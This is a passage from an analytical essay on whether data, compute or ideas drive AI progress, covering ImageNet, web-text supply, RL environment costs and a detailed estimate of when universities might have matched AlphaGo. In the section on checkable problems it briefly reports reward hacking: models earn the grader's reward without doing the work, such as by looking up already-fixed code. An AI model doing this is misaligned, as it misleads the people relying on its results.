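His choice of dates also favours his conclusion, because he tends to count from an algorithm's distant ancestor but from a dataset's latest edition. He treats Watson's documents as one year old because they were updated in 2010, although Wikipedia, one of their sources, began in 2001. He dates GoogLeNet's algorithm to 1989, although AlexNet, a much closer relative, appeared in 2012. He also uses an earlier date for DeepMind's algorithm, although DeepMind first published its combination of Q-learning with a deep network in 2013. Changing only these three dates makes the average age about 11 years for algorithms and 4 years for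 datasets, and reduces the ratio between them from nearly 7 to 2.6.

A short lag is also weak evidence of a bottleneck, because anything that people replace often will look like the last thing a system needed. All six systems ran on fairly new computers, so the same reasoning would show that hardware was the limit, as Kaufman's anonymous researcher believed.

Google's translation text is the hardest case to reconcile with the theory. In 2005 the company already had 1.8 trillion tokens, more than the 1.4 trillion that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. The two companies may have counted tokens differently, and DeepMind filtered its text more carefully. Even so, enough text for a modern language model existed about 17 years before Chinchilla, but researchers lacked the compute and methods to use it.

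Wissner-Gross also thought that, with the right training datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions and pass standardised examinations within a few years. GPT-4 did both in 2023, but it was a transformer, a design that Google published the year after his essay, and it used far more compute than any system of 2016.

### Four breakthroughs and their data

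In 2025 the AI researcher Jack Morris updated the argument in an essay that Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* reprints. He counts four breakthroughs behind modern language models and matches each to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before:

- Deep neural networks (2012) learned from ImageNet.
- Transformers (2017) learned from the text of the web.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022) used people's judgements of which answers were better.
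- Reasoning models (2024) learned from "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

Morris thinks the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that other designs might have done as well with the same data. He cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer in hundreds of ways, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same text. He takes this as a hint that a dataset limits how much any method can learn from it.

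The example shows that two good designs can learn about the same amount after a year of work on one of them, but not that a poor design would do as well. Morris suggests that without transformers the field might have settled for LSTMs, which are older recurrent networks. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that LSTMs would have needed about 350 times as much compute as early transformers at 2023 training budgets. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would be a delay of more than three and a half years with the same data.

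Only one of the four data sources was new when the breakthrough came. The web had held enormous amounts of text for well over a decade before 2017, people had always been available to judge answers, and compilers date from the 1950s. But models had now become good enough to learn from these sources. A model that never writes a working program, for example, can't learn from a compiler. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, gives the same explanation for the recent shift, saying that models can now attempt the tasks companies want to train them on.

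### ImageNet and 300 million more pictures

The image dataset ImageNet is the best evidence that a lack of data can hold back progress. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton University, started it around 2007, when most vision researchers were working on algorithms. Her group took thousands of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each. The group paid several workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check each picture, and kept it only if enough of them agreed on what it showed. The dataset grew to about 14 million images, and ImageNet's annual competition used about 1.2 million of them.

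ImageNet's most famous result was AlexNet's victory, but the dataset was also useful for other tasks. Researchers had far fewer labelled pictures for teaching a program to find objects in a scene or trace their outlines, so they first trained a network on ImageNet and then adjusted it for the new task.

In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued that fields such as language, unlike physics, may have no short, elegant theory to find. They also argued that simple methods with a lot of data often beat elaborate methods with less. They advised researchers to use data that already existed in bulk instead of waiting for someone to label it.

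Eight years later, another Google group tested how far this holds for images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that chips had become more powerful and networks larger every year since 2012, while the usual training set had stayed at about a million images. They trained a 101-layer network on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. They then adjusted the network for several tasks and compared it with one trained only on ImageNet before the adjustment. The scores below are out of 100.

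| Task | ImageNet only | With 300 million more images |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object (right answer among five guesses) | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| Find objects in everyday scenes (COCO) | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| Find objects (PASCAL VOC) | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| Trace the outlines of objects | 73.6 | 76.5 |

They also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Thompson and colleagues found a similar return to compute in chess and weather forecasting.

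ImageNet results allow a rough comparison between data and other factors. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4 percent in 2012. The 2017 network, trained on the same 1.2 million images, had an error rate of 6.1 percent on a slightly different test. Better designs and more compute removed over 60 percent of the errors with no new data, while 250 times as many images removed another 13 percent. Epoch AI later estimated that better algorithms for ImageNet were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months.

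The comparison probably understates the benefit of more data, for two reasons. It uses naming the objects in ImageNet, the task for which researchers already had the most labelled pictures, and the gains were larger on the other tasks. Sun and colleagues also thought they had underestimated the benefit, because they used training settings developed for a million images. They stopped after four passes through the data, which took two months on 50 GPUs, instead of the planned ten or so.

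Extra data helped large networks more than small ones. Using all 300 million images improved object detection by 3 points in a 152-layer network but by only 1.87 points in a 50-layer one. An earlier team had trained smaller networks on 100 million Flickr photographs and found that the gains levelled off. Sun and colleagues attributed this partly to the size of the networks, so a researcher without the compute for a large network might have concluded that more data would not help.

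### Ideas that make data

The expensive part of ImageNet was the labels. Google used an algorithm instead of people to label its collection of 300 million images, based on the surrounding web pages and users' behaviour. About a fifth of the labels were wrong, but the network still learned from them.

Language models need no labels, because the text itself supplies the next token the model has to predict. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and it turned text people had already posted online into training examples. The data became useful because of an old idea, which Morris traces to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s.

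In games, a program can generate its own training data through self-play, which means playing against itself. Because the rules determine who won, every extra hour of computing produces more examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, only on computer-generated examples.

Other gains come from selecting better data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) describes a team that removed duplicates and poor pages from a crawl of the web. Models trained on the remaining 5 trillion tokens were better than those trained on hand-assembled collections. Another team got its best results with about a tenth of the raw crawl. Villalobos and colleagues still expect only modest gains from further selection, because one such technique helped no more than adding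 20 percent more data would have.

Synthetic data, or text written by models, has a more mixed record. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, close to the number of high-quality words in the largest public crawl of the web. But models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text. Mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the output, as in mathematics and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a United Nations event in 2024 that the company had generated lots of synthetic data for its experiments, but that it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to feed it a quadrillion tokens of it (Fortune, 2024).

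Most estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data, so people who think data drives progress and people who think ideas do could both cite the gains from filtering a web crawl as evidence.

### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of public text from the size of the web. Google's index holds around 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their own median, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion. They then lowered the estimate because only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to use, and raised it because training a model on the same text several times can still improve it. Epoch AI gives the result as about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

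In 2024 the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of about 2.4 per year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The full forecast puts the date between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That date comes about a year earlier if companies keep training relatively small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

The growth rate also suggests that text had not yet been the bottleneck. If model size and data should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, then a fivefold increase in compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. Datasets grew about that fast, but they should have fallen behind if text had been scarcer than compute.

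Training a balanced model on the whole supply of 300 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, tens of thousands of times as much as Chinchilla. According to the scaling law, limited data added about 0.16 to Chinchilla's loss but would add only 0.04 to this model's, so even an infinite supply of similar text could reduce the loss by no more than that 0.04. Nobody has tested the formula at that size, and a small change in average loss can hide a large change in how accurate a model is on rare subjects.

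Other sources of data are smaller or harder to use than they look. Morris hopes for a breakthrough from YouTube, where people upload about 500 hours of video per minute. But Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the video on the web is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, less than three times the indexed text. Private posts and messages might bring the total stock of text to 3,000 trillion tokens. Using them would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously breach people's privacy. In 2023 Amodei estimated a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

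### Problems with checkable answers

Since 2024, AI companies have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in the business about how this works. A company needs an environment, the software in which the model acts, such as a folder of code or a copy of a shopping website. It also needs tasks, each with an instruction and a grader. The model attempts each task many times and learns from the differences between its scores.

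A model learns from a task by comparing its successful and failed attempts, so it learns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent. Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve, which doesn't happen to text in the same way. Graders are also hard to get right, because models find ways to earn the reward without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed.

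The table shows typical costs. The price of a simple website copy comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the compute estimate from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*.

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Compute to train on one task | About $2,400 |

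Mechanize gets $2,400 per task by assuming that each task is used five times and that each use takes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, which costs $480 at $15 per million tokens. The company sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that cheap tasks waste expensive compute. A laboratory may also pay less than $15 per million tokens to run its own model.

Chinese laboratories pay similar prices. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), a record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan. The laboratories have also begun to measure how much each purchase improves a model, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor.

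Estimates of total spending differ. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, Wing VC estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions a year, and expects laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both figures for Anthropic are small compared with its spending on compute and infrastructure. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts that spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

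The wider market for expert-made data is larger. An analyst quoted in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) estimates that the services of professionals who grade and correct models are worth at least $17 billion. Revenue figures for single companies are easier to interpret. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) cites a financial document showing that Mercor, one of the best-known suppliers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models. Those companies therefore paid Mercor about $560 million in six months, which is about 6 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the following three months.

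A cheap input can still be the bottleneck. If laboratories could buy good tasks as easily as computing time, they would presumably have moved more of their budget to tasks already. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that it is hard to manage them and maintain quality as the number of tasks grows.

The new data's contribution to models' abilities is harder to determine. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* argues that the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 came entirely from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, because the two share a base model. Even if that is right, post-training also uses compute and new methods, and no laboratory has published a breakdown of how much each contributes. Scale AI's head of product for environments told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work now involved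 reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. He also said that models carry over only some of what they learn to new situations. The less they carry over, the more progress depends on building environments for each kind of work.

### What it takes to produce data

Data is mostly not a separate driver of progress, because in each of these cases people produced it with money, compute and ideas. ImageNet needed Li's idea, photographs on the web, search engines to find them and money to pay the workers. Google used its search business and an algorithm to get 300 million labelled images. Self-play requires a set of rules and a computer. Reinforcement learning requires purchased tasks and the compute to generate the attempts the model learns from. At a given moment, though, data may well be the input in shortest supply.

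Web text is different because nobody wrote it to train AI, and AI companies can't afford to commission more on the same scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Better hardware contributed to web text, because cheap computers and networks made the web possible. But the text also took billions of people some thirty years to write, and faster chips in 1990 would not have made them write it much sooner.

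Expert labour may become the more lasting limit. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the doctors, lawyers and other specialists it hires, and their time doesn't get cheaper every year as computing does. Self-play avoided that cost because a program can judge every move using the rules of the game. Judging a medical diagnosis or a legal brief still takes an expert.

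## Would Go have taken nearly another decade on university budgets?

It would probably not have taken quite that long. On university budgets, a Go program would probably have beaten its first professional around 2019 or 2020 and the world's best players about two years later. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached these milestones in October 2015 and March 2016. The anonymous researcher's "nearly ten years" is within the plausible range, but only towards the slow end.

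The researcher told Kaufman that the hardware didn't exist earlier and that a company's resources then brought the result forward. These two claims need different evidence. The first implies that no amount of money would have produced AlphaGo in 2005, while the second implies that a university would have needed years longer even with the hardware on sale.

### Computer Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves instead of 80. It is also hard to tell who is ahead, because the number of stones on the board reveals very little, whereas a chess program can get a decent estimate by counting the pieces.

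Programs were therefore very weak for a long time. A stronger Go player can give a weaker one a handicap by letting them place several stones before play begins. The program that won the 1994 computer championship lost all three of its games against young players despite a 15-stone handicap. In 1998, strong humans could still beat programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, then at the University of Lille in France, introduced Monte Carlo tree search in his program Crazy Stone. The program repeats four steps thousands of times before each move:

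1. **Selection.** It starts from the current position and follows the moves that have worked best so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position it has not yet stored, it adds that position to its tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays the rest of the game very quickly with random or nearly random moves. Programmers call this a rollout.
4. **Update.** It records the winner at every position along the path.

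The program then plays the move it has tried most often in its simulations. The average result of thousands of random games gives a rough idea of who is winning, though a single game reveals almost nothing, so nobody has to write down rules for judging the board. Extra computing power also helps, because more simulations make the average more reliable.

Results improved quickly, as some well-known handicap games against professionals show.

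| Date | Program | Professional it beat | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 4 stones |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio | 4 stones |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | 4 stones |

The head start shrank by five stones in three and a half years, then stayed the same for the next two. Wei reports in *Notch one more for computers* that Ishida called Crazy Stone a "genius". Yoda lost by two and a half points, but according to an account that the American Go Association republished, he said the program eased up at the end and made the game look closer than it was. The table is a rough guide to strength, because these are single games and Takemiya and Ishida were former champions in their sixties.

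Ranks on KGS, a server where people and programs play Go, show a similar slowdown. Amateur ranks there run from beginner "kyu" grades up to 9 dan. Zen reached 5 dan in mid-2011 and 6 dan soon after, and 6 dan was still the best rank of any program when DeepMind compared them for its 2016 paper.

Universities and public research institutes did much of this work, and they sometimes had a lot of hardware. MoGo, from a group in Paris, ran on 800 processor cores of a Dutch supercomputer when it beat Kim.

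### Who said it was ten years away?

In the 2016 paper that announced AlphaGo, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that people had believed a win over a professional was "at least a decade away". They cite three publications for this, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2000 or 2002 was correct, since AlphaGo beat a professional in 2015. Only the 2014 source, an article in *Wired*, could show that experts were surprised.

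The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage traced the claim in that article to Coulom. Writing the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, said he knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on the question. Coulom knew as much about computer Go as anyone, but he was one person making a guess, and others guessed differently:

- Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in computer Go in 2011 and got superhuman play in four years.
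- Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most.
- One of Deep Blue's designers predicted in 2007 that a world-champion machine was possible within ten years. He had the date almost exactly right but expected it to work by brute-force search.

Brundage also reports that, about a year before AlphaGo, experts in game AI agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. This supports the anonymous researcher's account better than the dates do, because it shows that people in the field already thought limited effort was slowing progress.

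The forecasts also had different targets. The 2016 paper refers to beating a professional, while *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis's (2016) announcement on Google's research blog, says experts had expected another ten years before a computer beat one of the "elite group" of professionals. The best players in the world are much stronger than an ordinary professional. Even after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, the veteran game programmers Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland told Scientific American they expected Lee to win.

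### Networks that predict a human's move

Strong players notice good moves at a glance, without working through every continuation. In December 2014 two groups independently published convolutional networks that did something similar, predicting from a board position where an expert would play.

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained an eight-layer network to predict expert moves, using a single gaming GPU at the University of Edinburgh. Training took about four days on roughly 15 million positions. On games from the KGS server, the network predicted the expert's move 44.4 percent of the time, compared with a previous best of about 41 percent. It beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in at least 85 percent of games without looking ahead. It won 12 to 14 percent of games against Fuego, which used Monte Carlo tree search.

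Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a twelve-layer network on 50 GPUs and predicted expert moves with 55 percent accuracy. Chris Maddison was at the University of Toronto, but his three co-authors worked at DeepMind and Google Brain, so this does not count as a result on a university budget. The network won 97 percent of its games against GNU Go. A version combined with tree search beat the network alone in 87 percent of games.

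Clark and Storkey had proposed the same combination as the obvious next step. So by the end of 2014, two people at a university had the right idea and a working network. Nearly every increase in the network's size had made it more accurate, and they wrote that running time was their main limit.

Clark and Storkey's workaround for this limit shows how a small budget influences research. A Go position stays essentially the same when you reflect or rotate it, so each position can supply eight training examples. Training on all eight would have taken almost a month on their one GPU instead of four days. They built the symmetry into the network instead, by forcing certain weights to be equal, which raised accuracy by nearly two percentage points in a medium-sized test network. Maddison and colleagues tried similar constraints and found that they helped a small three-layer network but not a larger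 six-layer one. DeepMind later reported that the method made large networks worse, so it was no use to a group with fifty GPUs training networks of that size.

Facebook joined in 2015 with Darkforest, which also combined a network with tree search. According to Brundage, only one or two people worked on it, although the biggest version used 64 GPUs. It reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. The slowdown of 2012 to 2014 was therefore over before DeepMind published its method.

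### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind built AlphaGo in four stages.

1. **Imitation.** A "policy network" of 13 layers learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions on KGS, and reached 57 percent. The team also trained a much cruder predictor that was right only 24 percent of the time but needed 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The result beat the original network in more than 80 percent of games.
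3. **Judging positions.** A "value network" learned to predict the winner from a position alone. When the team trained it on human games it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. They solved this by generating 30 million new games by self-play and taking a single position from each.
4. **Search.** During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network suggested which moves to consider. To judge a new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout by the crude predictor.

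The search has to balance moves that look good against moves it has hardly examined. It picks the move with the highest value of

Q + 5 × P × √T / (1 + N)

- Q is the average result of the move so far, from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).
- P is the probability that the policy network gave the move.
- T is the number of visits to all moves from this position.
- N is the number of visits to this one.

Suppose T is 100. A favoured move with P = 0.40, N = 80 and Q = 0.20 scores about 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. A neglected move with P = 0.04, N = 3 and Q = 0.10 scores 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60, so the program examines the neglected move next. The bonus shrinks with every visit, so the program soon stops returning to the move unless it produces good results.

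The original imitation network worked better in this search than the version improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a wider variety of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. But the value network was better when it was trained on games played by the stronger, self-play version.

AlphaGo's third training stage is another case of a team using compute to produce missing data. Judging positions well had seemed impossible in Go, and the team managed it partly because they had enough compute to generate 30 million games by having the program play itself.

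### What the hardware added during play

DeepMind ran a tournament among versions of AlphaGo and the best existing Go programs, allowing up to five seconds a move. A gap of 230 Elo points is roughly one amateur dan rank.

| Player | Processors | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed over many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui, European champion | – | – | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
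| AlphaGo without the value network | 48 | 8 | 2,416 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone, no search | 48 | 8 | 1,517 |
| Pachi, an open-source program | 16 | 0 | 1,298 |

The distributed version beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. The single-machine version was rated only 18 Elo points below him, which means an expected score of about 47 percent against him, and it won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. DeepMind used 22 times as many GPUs to gain 250 points. The large cluster made victory more likely, but a single well-equipped server already played at about the level of a professional.

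Brundage emphasised hardware more. He noted that AlphaGo with one GPU would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. He concluded that AlphaGo's advance over earlier programs would look much smaller on equal hardware, and that one should also take into account its large dataset and team of 15 to 20 people.

His comparison depends heavily on the choice of one GPU. DeepMind tested different numbers at two seconds a move:

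| GPUs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 176 | 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 2,181 | 2,738 | 2,850 | 2,890 | 2,937 | 3,140 | 3,168 |

The second GPU added 557 points, more than the next 278 together. With one GPU, the two networks probably had to share a chip, which delayed results for the 40 search threads. With two, AlphaGo was about 800 points above Crazy Stone, and a university could easily have bought a second graphics card. The test still used all 48 processors, so it doesn't show how well AlphaGo would play on a cheap desktop, but it does show that most of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs didn't require a data centre during play.

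Beyond eight GPUs, adding more raised AlphaGo's rating only slightly. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, noted that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware brought only linear or slower growth in its rating, and that doing better would take new algorithms. To forecast the match with Lee, Brundage extended the same curve to about five minutes of thinking per move. He found that more hardware and thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level, a rating of around 3,500.

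The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the program in the 2016 paper version 13 and the one that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul version 18, so DeepMind went through several versions in five months.

The value network added 474 points, about half the gap between Crazy Stone and Fan Hui. The other half came from combining a good policy network with tree search, which Clark and Storkey had suggested and Facebook was already doing. A university group that did this without the value network would have had by far the best program in the world, but would still have lost nearly every game to Fan Hui.

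### What the training cost

The single machine used networks that DeepMind had trained on a cluster, so its modest size doesn't reflect most of the computing involved. The paper gives training times on 50 GPUs of three weeks for imitation, one day for self-play and one week for the value network, or 1,450 GPU-days in all. Generating the 30 million games took perhaps 100 more, assuming 250 moves a game and the speed that Maddison and colleagues reported for a similar network. The total is about 1,550 GPU-days, or a little over four GPU-years. Clark and Storkey's final network took four GPU-days.

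A laboratory with eight GPUs could have repeated this training in about six and a half months, a serious but feasible commitment for a university group. However, that figure leaves out failed attempts. The team also mentions a second pass in which the value network helped improve the self-play, so they ran at least the later stages twice.

The figure also helps test the claim that the hardware didn't exist earlier. If computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, as Cireşan and colleagues estimated, training that took a month on DeepMind's cluster in 2015 would have taken ten months to nearly three years on equally expensive equipment in 2010, and at least eight years in 2005. The researcher is therefore right about 2005, but by about 2012 a rich company could have done the training if someone had known what to build.

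In practice, both the method and the use of this hardware for machine learning were new. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* notes that researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning before 2012, and that most notable results of the next two years used one to eight. AlexNet's success with images, which was relevant to Go because a board is in effect a small image, also dated only from 2012. AlphaGo probably came within three or four years of the earliest date any buyer could have trained it, and much of that delay was due to missing ideas and experience.

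When Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer, announced the paper on a mailing list for Go programmers, one of them praised both the "interesting idea to train the value network" and the "surprising power of the cloud".

The company's staff may have mattered more than its GPUs. If 18 people worked on AlphaGo for a year and a half, they put in 27 person-years, which would have taken three people at a university nine years, almost exactly the researcher's estimate. This is an upper limit, because not everyone worked on AlphaGo full time and several universities would have shared their results. DeepMind had also recruited from the universities. David Silver wrote his doctoral thesis on computer Go at the University of Alberta, and Aja Huang had written a leading Go program as a student in Taiwan. Without the company, both might have continued this work on academic salaries and equipment. Google bought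 DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million according to a University of Alberta timeline, and could pay for more colleagues and computers to support their work.

### What came after AlphaGo

One might conclude from several programs that a university could have built AlphaGo, if small teams could match it cheaply soon afterward.

| Program | Developer | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | DeepMind | 4.9 million self-play games in 3 days; a larger version played 29 million in 40 days |
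| ELF OpenGo, 2018 | Facebook | About 2,000 GPUs for one and a half to two weeks |
| Leela Zero, from 2017 | Volunteers | Self-play on home computers for more than three years |
| KataGo, 2019 | David Wu | Fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days |

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. It used a single network to choose moves and evaluate positions, without rollouts. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. It could play on a single machine with four of Google's own AI chips, but its training took far more computation than AlphaGo's. It examined 1,600 continuations for each move, so 4.9 million training games of about 200 moves required around 1.6 trillion network evaluations. On 2014 graphics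 cards, those evaluations alone would have taken nearly 60 GPU-years, even with the smaller network of Maddison and colleagues.

A university could not have paid for that, and the gap between university budgets and the cost of the largest experiments was growing. Carey (2018), in a guest post for AI Impacts, cites OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. Chips don't get cheaper fast enough for a fixed budget to keep up with that growth.

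Others soon repeated the result. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against top professionals. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network would take about 1,700 years on one ordinary computer, so he started Leela Zero and asked volunteers to contribute their computers. Their machines varied so much that the total compute is hard to estimate. Leela Zero also benefited from adding ELF OpenGo's games to its training data.

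KataGo shows how far the price fell. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, surpassed Facebook's final network with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo trained for nineteen days on fewer than 30 GPUs, which is at most 1.5 GPU-years, or roughly $40,000 at about $3 per GPU-hour. Better methods had already reduced the compute DeepMind needed. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, a year after AlphaGo Zero, needed an eighth of its compute to reach the same level. GPU-years from 2015 and 2019 aren't directly comparable, though, because a 2019 GPU did far more work in a year.

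Perhaps the most relevant successor is the less famous Zen. In March 2016 its team began to rebuild the program around neural networks, with support from the Japanese company Dwango and help from the University of Tokyo. That November, running on a single machine with four GPUs, Zen played three games without a handicap against the veteran champion Cho Chikun and won one. It had stayed near 6 dan for years, but became competitive with professionals within eight months of starting the rebuild.

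But the Zen team had read the AlphaGo paper, so its cheap reproduction doesn't prove that the discovery could have been made cheaply. The team learned from the paper that a value network could work, which many experts had doubted. The paper also explained why training on human games fails, how to fix it, and which network to use in the search. Without it, a group whose first value network memorised its training games might reasonably have concluded that the sceptics were right. Wu could start from AlphaZero's complete method and measure his progress against Facebook's published network. The successors' costs show the price of the final run, but a pioneer also has to pay for failed attempts.

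The successors do show that efficient methods existed. If they had all needed thousands of GPUs, a university would never have built a comparable program on the hardware of the time, however clever its researchers were. It is still uncertain how long a poorer group would have needed to find those methods.

### How long would a university have needed?

A rough calculation shows how failed attempts affect the date. Suppose a university group had 16 GPUs at the start of 2015, kept them all busy, and could double their performance every two years on the same budget. One complete training of AlphaGo would take about three months on the original GPUs. If the group needed the equivalent of 20 trainings to find the design, it would finish in three years. If it needed 100, it would finish in just under seven years, compared with 27 on the original GPUs. This supports the researcher's general picture,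 because most of the work becomes affordable as hardware improves. Underestimating the number of trainings fivefold, as 20 instead of 100, would shift the date by less than four years.

Other methods give different dates for a program of roughly Fan Hui's strength, or in two cases for superhuman play.

| Basis | Date |
|---|---|
| Handicap games, trend from 2008 to 2012 | Early 2015 |
| Yamashita's extrapolation from 2011 (superhuman) | 2015 |
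| Handicap games, trend from 2008 to 2014 | Autumn 2018 |
| Bowling's estimate from 2015 (superhuman) | 2020 at the latest |
| 16 GPUs and 20 to 100 complete trainings | 2018 to late 2021 |
| Three people doing AlphaGo's 27 person-years | About 2023 |
| Zen's server rank, trend from 2011 to 2016 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Coulom's ten years from 2014 | About 2024 |

The handicap trends extend the earlier rate of progress to the programs' remaining four-stone disadvantage. That rate was 1.4 stones a year from 2008 to 2012, or 0.9 including the two years without progress. The rank trend uses Zen's rise from 5 dan in 2011 to a brief 7 dan in 2016, about 0.44 ranks a year. Crazy Stone was 979 Elo points, or 4.3 ranks, below Fan Hui, and closing that gap at that rate would have taken nearly ten years. Starting from Zen's 7 dan instead of Crazy Stone's 6 dan shortens the estimate by about two years.

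The slowest dates are probably too late because they extend a trend drawn mainly from the years before Go programs used neural networks. Darkforest, which used one, gained two or three ranks in months. Universities would also have benefited from ideas that companies developed for other purposes. Microsoft researchers published residual networks for image recognition in December 2015, and anybody could have used them in Go for free. DeepMind later found that this design improved AlphaGo by more than 600 Elo points.

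The earliest dates are probably too early, since the trend behind them no longer held by 2014. Ratings from games between programs can also exaggerate differences in strength, as Hippke's chess experiments showed. Only AlphaGo's ten games against Fan Hui connect the programs' ratings to his.

Most of this evidence fits a first university win over a professional in 2019 or 2020, though any year from 2017 to 2025 is plausible. The best players were about 600 rating points stronger than Fan Hui, and closing that gap would have taken perhaps another two years. Universities would then have beaten the best players seven or eight years after Coulom's 2014 forecast, whereas DeepMind did it in two.

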